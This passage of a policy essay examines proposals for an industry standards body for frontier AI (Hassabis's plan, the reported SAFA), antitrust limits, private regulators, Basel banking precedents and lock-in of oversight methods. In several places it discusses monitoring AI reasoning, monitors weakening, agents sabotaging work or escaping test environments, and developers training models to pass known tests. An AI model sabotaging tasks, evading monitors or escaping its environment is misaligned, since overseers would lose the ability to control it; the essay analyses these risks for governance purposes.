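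At first, labs would submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would write the first tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write tests that the labs hadn't seen, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis doesn't say when the body would switch to unseen tests, or whether it would have to do so before the tests became compulsory. If it switched afterwards, the law would for a time require models to pass tests that their own developers had helped to write.

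The federal government would oversee the body, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Hassabis doesn't say which agency would supervise it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA.

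A model would count as "frontier" if it scored high enough on benchmarks the body chose and regularly updated. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, while start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. This definition would cover a powerful model trained with too little compute to meet the thresholds in American state laws. But it would also let the body decide which companies it regulates.

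Hassabis also suggests that the tests could "ensure best practices", such as watermarking AI-generated images and having models produce readable reasoning. Both examples are methods rather than results. Google DeepMind already has a watermark, SynthID, and labs already monitor their models' written reasoning. If this part of the plan became compulsory, a developer whose models reason without writing much down might be unable to release them in the United States, however well it oversaw them in other ways. Readable reasoning does have safety value, and Hassabis mentions it only as an example. Still, few public statements by lab heads come closer to asking for a particular oversight method to be mandatory.

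Hassabis expects labs to work with the body to fix serious flaws discovered after release. This would be another difficulty for developers of open-weight models because, unlike companies that run their models on their own computers, they can't change the copies people have downloaded.

The plan was popular with other technology executives. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who the year before had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts the plan with Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model immediately. The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to Congress would not let any agency block a model without a court's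 approval.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Almost all other public information comes from unnamed sources who spoke to one outlet, The Information. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks two days before OpenAI's statement. On 24 September, its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the tentative name as the Standards Authority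 for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Many other outlets have repeated these details, but none seems to have confirmed them independently. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that SAFA had launched.

One of the fullest accounts of the plan is in Chinese, by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks for SAFA:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
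- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, who could join or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The published accounts do not explain what SAFA could do to a lab that ignored its standards. They mention possible leaders from both political parties, and possible scientific advisers including Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

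The labs first wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis proposed. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Stan mentions only that the order lacked support inside the administration. If 李's account is right, the labs didn't choose to avoid supervision, and opposition from Meta and Nvidia helped bring about an unsupervised body.

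SAFA's standards could acquire some legal force even if no official supervises their drafting. A standard that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed on would be an obvious candidate for the "industry-consensus best practices" in California's law. If SAFA also writes auditing standards and certifies auditors, Illinois officials may adopt its work for their state's compulsory audits because nothing else is available.

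### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who work in the industry and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its members fund it through fees, so it resembles the body the labs have in mind. But its authority comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

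| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first, then compulsory testing | Undecided |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves most rules and can overturn penalties | Federal, with no agency named | None |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No US deployment for a model that fails, once testing is compulsory | Not announced |

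A broker can't leave FINRA when it becomes strict, because membership is compulsory. A lab could presumably resign from SAFA if it disliked a standard, and the other labs would know this when they wrote it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice had the same weakness.

SEC supervision protects small brokers as well as the public, because FINRA must publish most proposed rules for comment and the SEC can reject a rule that burdens competition unnecessarily. American courts also limit what a private body can do without such supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private organisation exercise that much government power alone. If Congress made SAFA's standards binding and left SAFA to enforce them, an agency would therefore have to supervise SAFA.

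That agency need not be the SEC, although Kahn calls it the only one with explicit authority to supervise self-regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the power grid. NERC may be a better precedent for AI than FINRA because its standards are meant to prevent large accidents. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a major blackout, and its standards were voluntary for almost four decades. Congress authorized compulsory standards in 2005, two years after another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, and the first took effect in 2007. Hassabis expects formal rules to follow "quickly" once the tests work, but the grid's history suggests that they may come only after a disaster.

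Even with its legal powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it, and that a former head of enforcement thinks its fines are too low. SLCG, a firm that advises on securities litigation, found that FINRA restricted no brokerages in the first year after gaining the power to label them high-risk, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG's business depends on disputes with brokers, so it has a reason to look for such cases.

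Academic studies point the same way. In 2014 the law professor Andrew Tuch examined FINRA's regulation of investment bankers and found that it rarely disciplined them over their work for corporate clients. The low number of cases could reflect either good behaviour or poor enforcement, but other research shows that many brokers with bad records keep working. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of those who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of these found work in the industry again within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

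Egan and colleagues could do this research only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories. SAFA might do as much good by publishing incident reports as by certifying auditors, because anyone could then check whether a certified auditor had missed something.

FINRA also inspects a much larger share of brokers than the SEC does of investment advisers. In the early 2010s the SEC, with no self-regulator to help, inspected roughly one in ten registered advisers a year, while FINRA and the SEC together inspected about half of all brokers. Lenient inspection may still be better than almost none, which is the best argument for industry funding.

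### The objections and who makes them

The Canadian AI developer Cohere attacked the project in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* two days before OpenAI confirmed it. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading labs "a cartel by any other name" for wanting both to write the rules and to loosen competition law.

Gomez compares the plan to credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC began to rely on ratings from three agencies in its capital rules, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds. Gomez notes that only three agencies were recognised 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

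The comparison is a good warning about official labels, although Gomez omits some of the history. The SEC recognised several more agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. In 2006 Congress opened recognition to any agency that met published criteria, but the same three still dominate the market. SEC recognition wasn't their only advantage, but once they had used it to build their reputations, opening it to others changed little. SAFA could have a similar effect if it spent its first years certifying only its founders' models and auditors.

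Cohere has its own commercial interests. It sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports Gomez's warning about depending on foreign suppliers. That warning is an argument for buying from Cohere rather than from an American lab, and an American seal of approval would make the argument less persuasive.

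Under Hassabis's plan, Cohere might not have to do anything, because its models might not qualify as frontier. The rule would then raise its rivals' costs without raising its own. But customers could still treat certification as a sign of quality and favor certified companies, much as websites dropped small technology vendors after Europe's privacy law took effect. Hassabis encouraged this view when he told Axios that frontier status would be a "prestige kind of asset". Gomez therefore has a reason to worry about the label even if Cohere never has to take the tests.

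Meta's objection is harder to assess because the company seems to have published little to explain it. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Zuckerberg does not want to be part of a cartel of AI companies, and 李 describes both Zuckerberg and Huang as sceptical of new AI regulation in general. Meta has opposed most binding rules since 2023 and has released many open-weight models, which SAFA's standards could eventually restrict. Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI developer, so it would lose customers if standards kept developers out of the market. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia signed a July letter in favour of open-weight models. Nichols (2026) says in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Anthropic did not sign it.

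SAFA has a rival, the Open Secure AI Alliance. If the Alliance published different standards, neither group could easily claim to speak for the whole industry. A state official looking for "industry-consensus" practices would then have to choose between them or conclude that there was no consensus. For anyone worried about labs steering oversight standards, two competing standards would be better than one, although developers might follow the weaker.

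Meta and many developers of open models, who object to SAFA's plan, are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although they could later if their models become capable enough. The founders would take on the burden of evaluation first, so the plan doesn't look like a simple attempt to burden competitors. But the excluded companies would have little say over standards that might bind them later, and 李 mentions industry worries that open-source developers in particular would struggle to take part.

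Researchers without a competing product have criticised the plan as too weak. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the non-profit LawZero and chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice, suggested to Kahn's readers that Hassabis's proposal would be acceptable with independent audits and a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. SAFA's plan includes independent audits but, as far as anyone has reported, no such timetable.

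### Who could do the testing instead

The labs' best reply is that the government lacks the capacity to do this work. Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. These members are unnamed and have a stake in the answer, but CAISI's recent history supports their doubt. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A private body could pay more than the government and would be less exposed to this kind of politics.

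The shortage is a reason to have the labs pay for testing, but not to let them control it. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which uses the money to hire reviewers while remaining a public agency. Critics complain that the fees make the agency too eager to please the industry, but drug companies still don't appoint its leaders or write the rules for approving their own products. Congress could fund CAISI with a similar fee on frontier labs without giving them any board seats to fill.

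Fees would require legislation, however, while SAFA could start work without it. Without SAFA, each lab may continue to decide for itself what to test and report until Congress acts. A common form for incident reports would let outsiders compare the labs' records, even if the labs wrote the form. Certifying auditors is riskier, because auditors would then depend on the labs for approval as well as payment.

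### Antitrust and the proposed exemption

The labs also want to be sure that cooperating on safety is legal. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so courts won't consider their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition.

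An agreement among the labs on a test or a form for incident reports would probably fall under the rule of reason, but an agreement to slow down is much riskier. Lawfare, a legal publication, warns that a coordinated pause would be illegal per se if a court considered it a restriction on output. It discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs, so it would face this legal risk unless the government ordered the slowdown.

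Good intentions may not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineering society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

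Several groups have therefore asked for an exception. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust cases may deter labs from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly benefit the public. Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety work as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, or that the antitrust agencies could issue guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, asked those agencies for "clear antitrust safe harbors". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request "a ruse", but they too accept that some safety talks should go ahead.

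It would be easy to defend a narrow exemption for information that helps other labs avoid an accident, such as how an agent escaped its test environment. Other kinds of cooperation mix safety with commercial advantage. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that American labs aren't working together to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones. That may be a security problem, but those developers also sell cheaper alternatives to the labs' products. An exemption for coordinated pauses in developing dangerous models would be the hardest to limit, because labs could also use it to delay expensive competition.

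A 2004 statute already gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government can avoid triple damages. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. SAFA could therefore reduce its own legal risk by admitting Cohere, Meta and open-weight developers, but the statute would not protect the companies that take part. If the labs asked for a broader exemption without similar conditions, Gomez's charge would be much more convincing.

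The labs would not need an antitrust exemption to follow a federal order to pause, since obeying the law isn't conspiring. They need one for a slowdown mainly because the government has left them to arrange it themselves.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed regulatory markets, another way to use private expertise. Clark worked at OpenAI when they published the first version in 2019 and co-founded Anthropic two years later. Hadfield, a legal scholar, has also advised OpenAI. Like SAFA, their idea has roots in the labs, but it would give the labs less control.

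The government would first decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable rate of a given type of accident. It would then license private regulators that could show their methods achieved those results. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the government's targets. The government would check their work and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

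Several oversight methods could coexist under this system. If one regulator insisted on reading a model's written reasoning, a developer with a better technique could hire a different regulator that accepted that technique. SAFA would more likely settle on a single standard, and its founders already use similar methods.

Competition could also make regulators lenient, as it did with rating agencies. *Both eyes open* modelled this problem and found that the result depends heavily on how the government pays private regulators. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators then have little reason to invent better methods. The paper recommends paying them routinely and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. The government would have to find what they had missed, which again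 requires public testing capacity.

The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few customers. A regulator with three large clients would lose perhaps a third of its income if it offended one of them. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had a milder form of the same weakness because each lab would hire its own private auditor. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, CAISI would license these auditors, and they would judge whether a lab's precautions were adequate, not just whether the lab had followed its own framework.

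An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned these factories' auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is far easier than judging a frontier model, so repeat checks would be harder for AI. But SAFA could collect the labs' money in a common fund and assign their auditors without waiting for Congress, if the labs were willing to let it choose them.

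## How a mandate can lock in one oversight method

Auditors who don't depend on the labs may be more honest, but they still have to check for whatever the rule requires. If a rule names an oversight method and researchers then find a better one, auditors will keep checking for the old one until someone changes the rule. The critics' fifth premise is that this change would come late or never. Economists have shown how an inferior method can stay dominant, and bank regulators took two decades to replace one they had adopted from the industry. But the AI rules adopted so far require very few specific methods, so they can't lock in much yet.

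### How an early lead can last

Many technologies become more useful as more people use them. For instance, a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same gauge, as the economic-history article *Path dependence* explains. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled competition between two such technologies in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

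In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, but all of them gain from choosing what earlier adopters chose. Suppose an adopter values A at *a* and B at *b* when nobody else uses either, and each earlier user of a technology adds *r* to its value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

*L* > (*b* − *a*) / *r*

where *L* is A's lead, the number of earlier users of A minus the number of earlier users of B. If several people who prefer A happen to arrive first, the lead can pass this point. Everyone who comes later then chooses A, and the lead keeps growing. Arthur concluded that an economy can become locked in to a technology that isn't necessarily the efficient one, and that standard taxes and subsidies won't easily get it out.

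Suppose ten AI developers each need a way to catch sabotage by AI agents (all numbers here are invented). Method A reads an agent's written reasoning, and method B reads its internal activity. If only one developer uses a method, A is worth $10m a year to it and B is worth $12m. Each additional developer using the same method adds $1m a year to its value for each user, because the companies share software and hire one another's engineers. Three developers adopted A before B existed.

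| Other developers using A | Value of A to the next developer | Value of B, which nobody uses yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $12m |
| 1 | $11m | $12m |
| 2 | $12m | $12m |
| 3 | $13m | $12m |
| 9 | $19m | $12m |

B is always worth $2m more than A when both have the same number of users. But the fourth developer chooses A because three others already use it, and that makes A worth $14m to the fifth. Once all ten use A, each gets $19m a year, compared with $21m if they all used B. A developer that switched alone would drop to $12m. Even if switching cost nothing, nine of the ten would have to move together before they gained anything.

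Acting early would have been much cheaper. A subsidy of just over $1m would have persuaded the fourth developer to choose B, and a token payment would then have persuaded the fifth. The sixth would have chosen B without any help.

### The keyboard and its critics

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had survived largely by chance. Its designers arranged the keys in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Later machines jammed less, but by then typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines and new typists learned QWERTY too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it, even though David cited US Navy experiments in which typists' extra speed repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days.

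Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined this evidence in 1990. They found the Navy's report poorly documented and suspected that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, had been involved in the experiments. In a more careful government study from 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who had extra practice on QWERTY. The evidence that the keyboard is a case of an inefficient design winning is weak, although IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote an early version of the model, still presents it as one.

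Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more broadly that lock-in to a clearly worse technology should be rare, because someone can make money by ending it. In the example, the ten developers would together gain $20m a year by moving to B. A company that sold B could give it away until enough of them had switched, then charge for it. This is a good reason not to assume that a method is bad just because it came first. But the argument depends on customers being free to switch, and a legal mandate can take that freedom away.

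### What a legal requirement adds

Suppose a law requires every developer to use A or an alternative that the regulator has approved. Getting B approved costs the developer the equivalent of $4m a year in trials, lawyers and time spent answering the regulator's questions. B is then worth $8m to its first user, less than A is worth with no other users. B would now lose even if both methods had arrived on the same day, whereas without the law it lost only because it arrived late.

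The mandate also creates less visible obstacles to using B. Auditors learn to inspect A, so a developer that uses B has to train its auditor, while one that uses A gets a quick audit. An engineer who wants to improve B has to justify spending money on work that earns no credit with the regulator, so B may never become good enough to justify the cost of approval. A company that might have profited by ending the lock-in now has to persuade a regulator as well as its customers.

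A rule can also lock in an old version of a standard. When a US agency incorporates a private standard by reference, it incorporates one edition. If the standards body later publishes a better edition, the law still requires the old one until the agency changes its rule. The federal workplace rule on flammable liquids is still based largely on a 1969 fire-protection standard, which its publisher has revised many times since.

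But governments can also end a lock-in that a market can't. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning, which drivers could not have arranged themselves. A law requiring B would make all ten developers in the example better off. But the regulator would have to know that B was better, and it would be relying for information largely on companies that all use A.

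### How banks' own models became the rule

Banking is the closest precedent for turning an industry's internal methods into law. Regulators require banks to fund themselves partly with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from leading economies, sets international minimums. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators want them to, because borrowing is cheaper.

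In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks would need against trading losses. According to its *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995), many banks argued that the more sophisticated banks had models that measured risk far more accurately, and that making those banks calculate everything twice would be wasteful. The Committee studied several banks' models, tested some in 1994, and changed its mind. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the main change as a response to "the industry's request" to use in-house models.

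The models estimated "value-at-risk", here a loss that a bank's trading positions should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average estimate over the previous sixty business days, so an average of $10m required at least $30m. Many banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high, and some said their models were too precise to need one. The Basel Committee accepted the banks' method but kept the multiplier, partly because markets produce extreme losses more often than the models assumed. It also limited how far models could reduce the charge for one type of risk, since the industry had not yet agreed on how to measure it.

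In 1995 the Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on an alternative that would have let each bank choose how to estimate its losses. Under "pre-commitment", a bank would state the most it expected to lose over a period and face a penalty if it lost more. The Board admitted that many practical details were unresolved, and the idea never became a rule.

The new trading rules would cover only about 25 big American banks and a few smaller ones, but American Banker's *Basel Committee to Grapple With Market Risk at Meeting* reported that relying on banks' own models could set a precedent for much more of the industry. The Committee followed that precedent in 1999, when it began to plan similar rules for ordinary loans, which matter far more to most banks. To find out what was possible, it surveyed around thirty banks that national supervisors had picked for their well-developed rating systems.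 The Committee's *Range of Practice in Banks' Internal Ratings Systems* (2000) states that the findings would "clearly guide" its work on the rules.

A sensible regulator might work this way, and it also turns current practice into law without anyone lobbying for it. The Basel Committee was selective about which bank practices it accepted. Its *Summary of responses received on the report 'Credit Risk Modelling'* explains that it declined to rely on models of a bank's whole loan portfolio because of problems with data and validation.

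Under the resulting agreement, Basel II, a bank with an approved model could use its own estimate of how likely each borrower was to default. Banks without one used standard weights. Few small banks could afford the models. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, cites the Committee's 2006 study, in which capital requirements fell by up to 26.7 per cent for banks using the most advanced approach and rose by 1.7 per cent for those using the standard one. The Committee had set out to avoid lowering the overall level of capital and to make competition more equal. Lall blames capture by large international banks, which joined the negotiations first.

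### What happened in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to study 1,603 German banks. Only 45, mostly very large, adopted their own models after Basel II took effect in 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and only after a bank had used a model internally for at least three years. So for several years, the capital these banks had to hold depended on their own estimates for some loans but not for others. They reported a probability of default for both.

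| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital set by standard weights | Capital set by the bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Average default risk that banks reported | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks slightly overestimated default risk on loans where their estimates did not affect capital, and greatly underestimated it where a low estimate saved them money. The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of the banks at once, one using its own model to set capital for the loan and the other still waiting for approval to do so. Estimates of the same company's chance of defaulting within a year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined capital.

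If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7bn of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. The underestimates were worse at banks that were short of capital and in loans made after the reform. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans when supervisors approved a model, a change the supervisors would have noticed.

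The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This counts against the innocent explanation that banks tend to win the loans their models misjudge, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it a cheaper loan. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they say that their results could be explained by overwhelmed supervisors as well as by captured ones. They make no judgement on whether the reform did more harm than good.

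The 45 banks then increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. That comparison is weaker evidence, because large and small banks differ in many ways and the financial crisis began soon afterwards. But within the 45 banks, lending also grew about 8 per cent more in the portfolios that used the models.

Repairs took a long time. In 2016 the Committee replaced value-at-risk for trading with a measure that takes better account of extreme losses, twenty years after acknowledging that value-at-risk handled them poorly. The EU later postponed its version until at least 2027. For loans, the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) aimed to reduce excessive differences in how banks measured risk, after many people had lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* announced a floor that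 would stop a bank's own models from bringing its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* notes that this limits the reduction from using models to 27.5 per cent. The floor was due to start in 2022 and take five years to phase in, but the pandemic delayed it and the EU began applying its version only in 2025.

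This partly supports the critics' premise. Regulators did replace a method they had taken from the industry, and in 2017 they stopped accepting banks' own models for losses from fraud and system failures, but it took a financial crisis and about two decades.

The critics' argument overlooks another problem with the Basel rules. The rules gave each bank discretion over its own model instead of requiring every bank to use the same one, and banks used that discretion to their advantage. A regulator that avoids lock-in by letting each lab choose how to measure its own safety could face the same problem. The problem would also be harder to detect than in banking, because thousands of loans default every year, while the disasters that AI oversight is supposed to prevent are rare or have never happened.

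### Which methods the AI rules name

| Text | Methods it names | Are they compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the riskiest general-purpose models | Adversarial testing, as part of evaluating the model | Yes, but the Act doesn't say how to do it |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests such as red-teaming and uplift studies; safeguards such as filtering outputs and making written reasoning more transparent | No, they are examples |
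| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No technique for overseeing a model; Illinois adds an outside audit | Only the audit |
| China's requirements for generative AI services | A bank of at least 2,000 test questions | Yes |

The Chinese rule is the only clear design standard in the table. The EU Code treats transparent reasoning as one of several emerging safeguards that a company might choose. It also says that if a company can show equal or better results with more efficient methods, others should consider adopting those methods. California's incident reports cover some cases where a model gets around monitoring, but the law doesn't specify what that monitoring should include. Neither Europe's standards committee nor the labs' planned standards body has published a standard for overseeing frontier models.

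However, a law can go out of date even if it doesn't name a technique. The EU AI Act lets companies change their oversight methods, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries and risks that stay fairly stable after release. These assumptions suit a program that sorts job applications better than an agent that plans its own work and uses other software.

The current texts therefore give little evidence that the law has already locked in the labs' methods. If lock-in happens, it will more likely begin with the "best practices" clauses, an auditor's checklist or a later technical standard.

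### If a rule required monitoring of written reasoning

Monitoring models' written reasoning is a good test case because the leading labs already do it and Demis Hassabis has mentioned readable reasoning as a practice that tests could ensure. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

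Suppose that all ten developers use method A, which reads written reasoning, and that its basic value falls from $10m to $2m because it has become less dependable. With nine other users, it is still worth $11m to each developer. Without a mandate, a developer would do better to switch to B, which is worth $12m even to a single user. With the mandate, the cost of approval reduces B's value to $8m, so everyone stays with A. The example somewhat overstates A's remaining value, since shared software for a failing method would lose value too. But each company would continue to pass its audits, and a regulator that checked only compliance would not notice the problem.

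There is still a serious argument for requiring a model to have readable reasoning before it can be released. Whether its reasoning stays readable depends partly on how its developer trains it, and the rule would give labs a strong reason to preserve that readability. Without the rule, a lab might give it up for a small gain in performance, and its competitors might then feel they had to do the same. If nothing else works as well yet, locking in readable reasoning for a few years could be worthwhile.

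That argument supports requiring companies to show that their monitor still catches what it should, rather than just requiring them to run one. A company can run a monitor every day without learning much. A better rule would also say what the company must do when the monitor no longer catches what it should, such as giving its agents less access to important systems.

### Making room for a better method

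A performance standard allows any oversight method that achieves the required result, so it seems to avoid lock-in. But applying one means measuring that result, and there is not yet an agreed measure of how well a developer oversees its models.

The rule suggested earlier would require oversight to catch at least 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage planted by an independent tester. The main obstacle is that nobody knows whether planted sabotage resembles what a more capable model would do by itself. Bank supervisors could at least compare a trading model's predictions with about 250 days of real profits and losses each year. The number of tests needed is a smaller problem. If a monitor catches all of the first 59 planted acts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the standard for sabotage of that kind, because a monitor that caught only 95 per cent would have less than a 5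 per cent chance of doing so (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the banks' models would have been enough. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. For AI, this is an argument for changing the tests often, keeping them secret from developers, and adding something like the Basel floor. Under such a floor, a developer could use its own oversight method and measurements, but would also have to pass a simple common test it hadn't designed. The common test would be cruder, but it would limit how much a company could gain by measuring itself too favorably.

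An equivalence clause keeps a design standard but lets companies use another method if it works at least as well. Such clauses can work in practice, as in aviation, where American regulators routinely approve other ways to comply with their safety orders. But an aviation order usually concerns a specific defect, such as a cracked part, so engineers can judge whether another repair would fix it. It is much harder to show that one way of overseeing an AI agent is as good as another, and a cautious official may accept only methods that closely resemble the one in the rule.

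The clause may also discourage developers from applying first, because the first applicant pays for the trials and its competitors can copy the method once the regulator has approved it. Governments could pay for the comparison or have a public institute carry it out. In the example, that would remove the $4m cost that the mandate had added. Letting tool makers and university researchers apply for approval would also help.

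Review dates are easier to write into a rule, but they only oblige someone to look at it. From the start, the Basel Committee reserved the right to revise its model rules, but the biggest changes still took twenty years. Regular revision can undo a bad decision, though. Steel companies kept plastic conduit out of the American electrical code in 1980 but lost their advantage in later editions. AI methods change much faster than wiring, so a review every few years could leave a rule out of date most of the time. A regulator would do better to review a required method whenever there was strong evidence that the method was getting worse, and would need the legal power to act on its findings. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have left any stricter standards to Congress.

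A sunset clause goes further by making the rule expire unless someone renews it, which puts the burden on those who want to keep the old method. But useful laws can expire too. The American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Expiry would also suit any lab that wanted weaker rules, since it would only have to delay the renewal.

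Legislators could avoid much of this lock-in by making the approval of a method expire while the duty it serves stays in force. A law might permanently require developers to detect sabotage by their agents, while a regulation approved particular methods for two years at a time. If the regulator did not renew a method, developers would still have to detect sabotage, but they would have to show that the method they used was good enough. Smaller developers would probably find that harder than following a list, so the regulator would need to publish the evidence behind its earlier approvals for them to build on.
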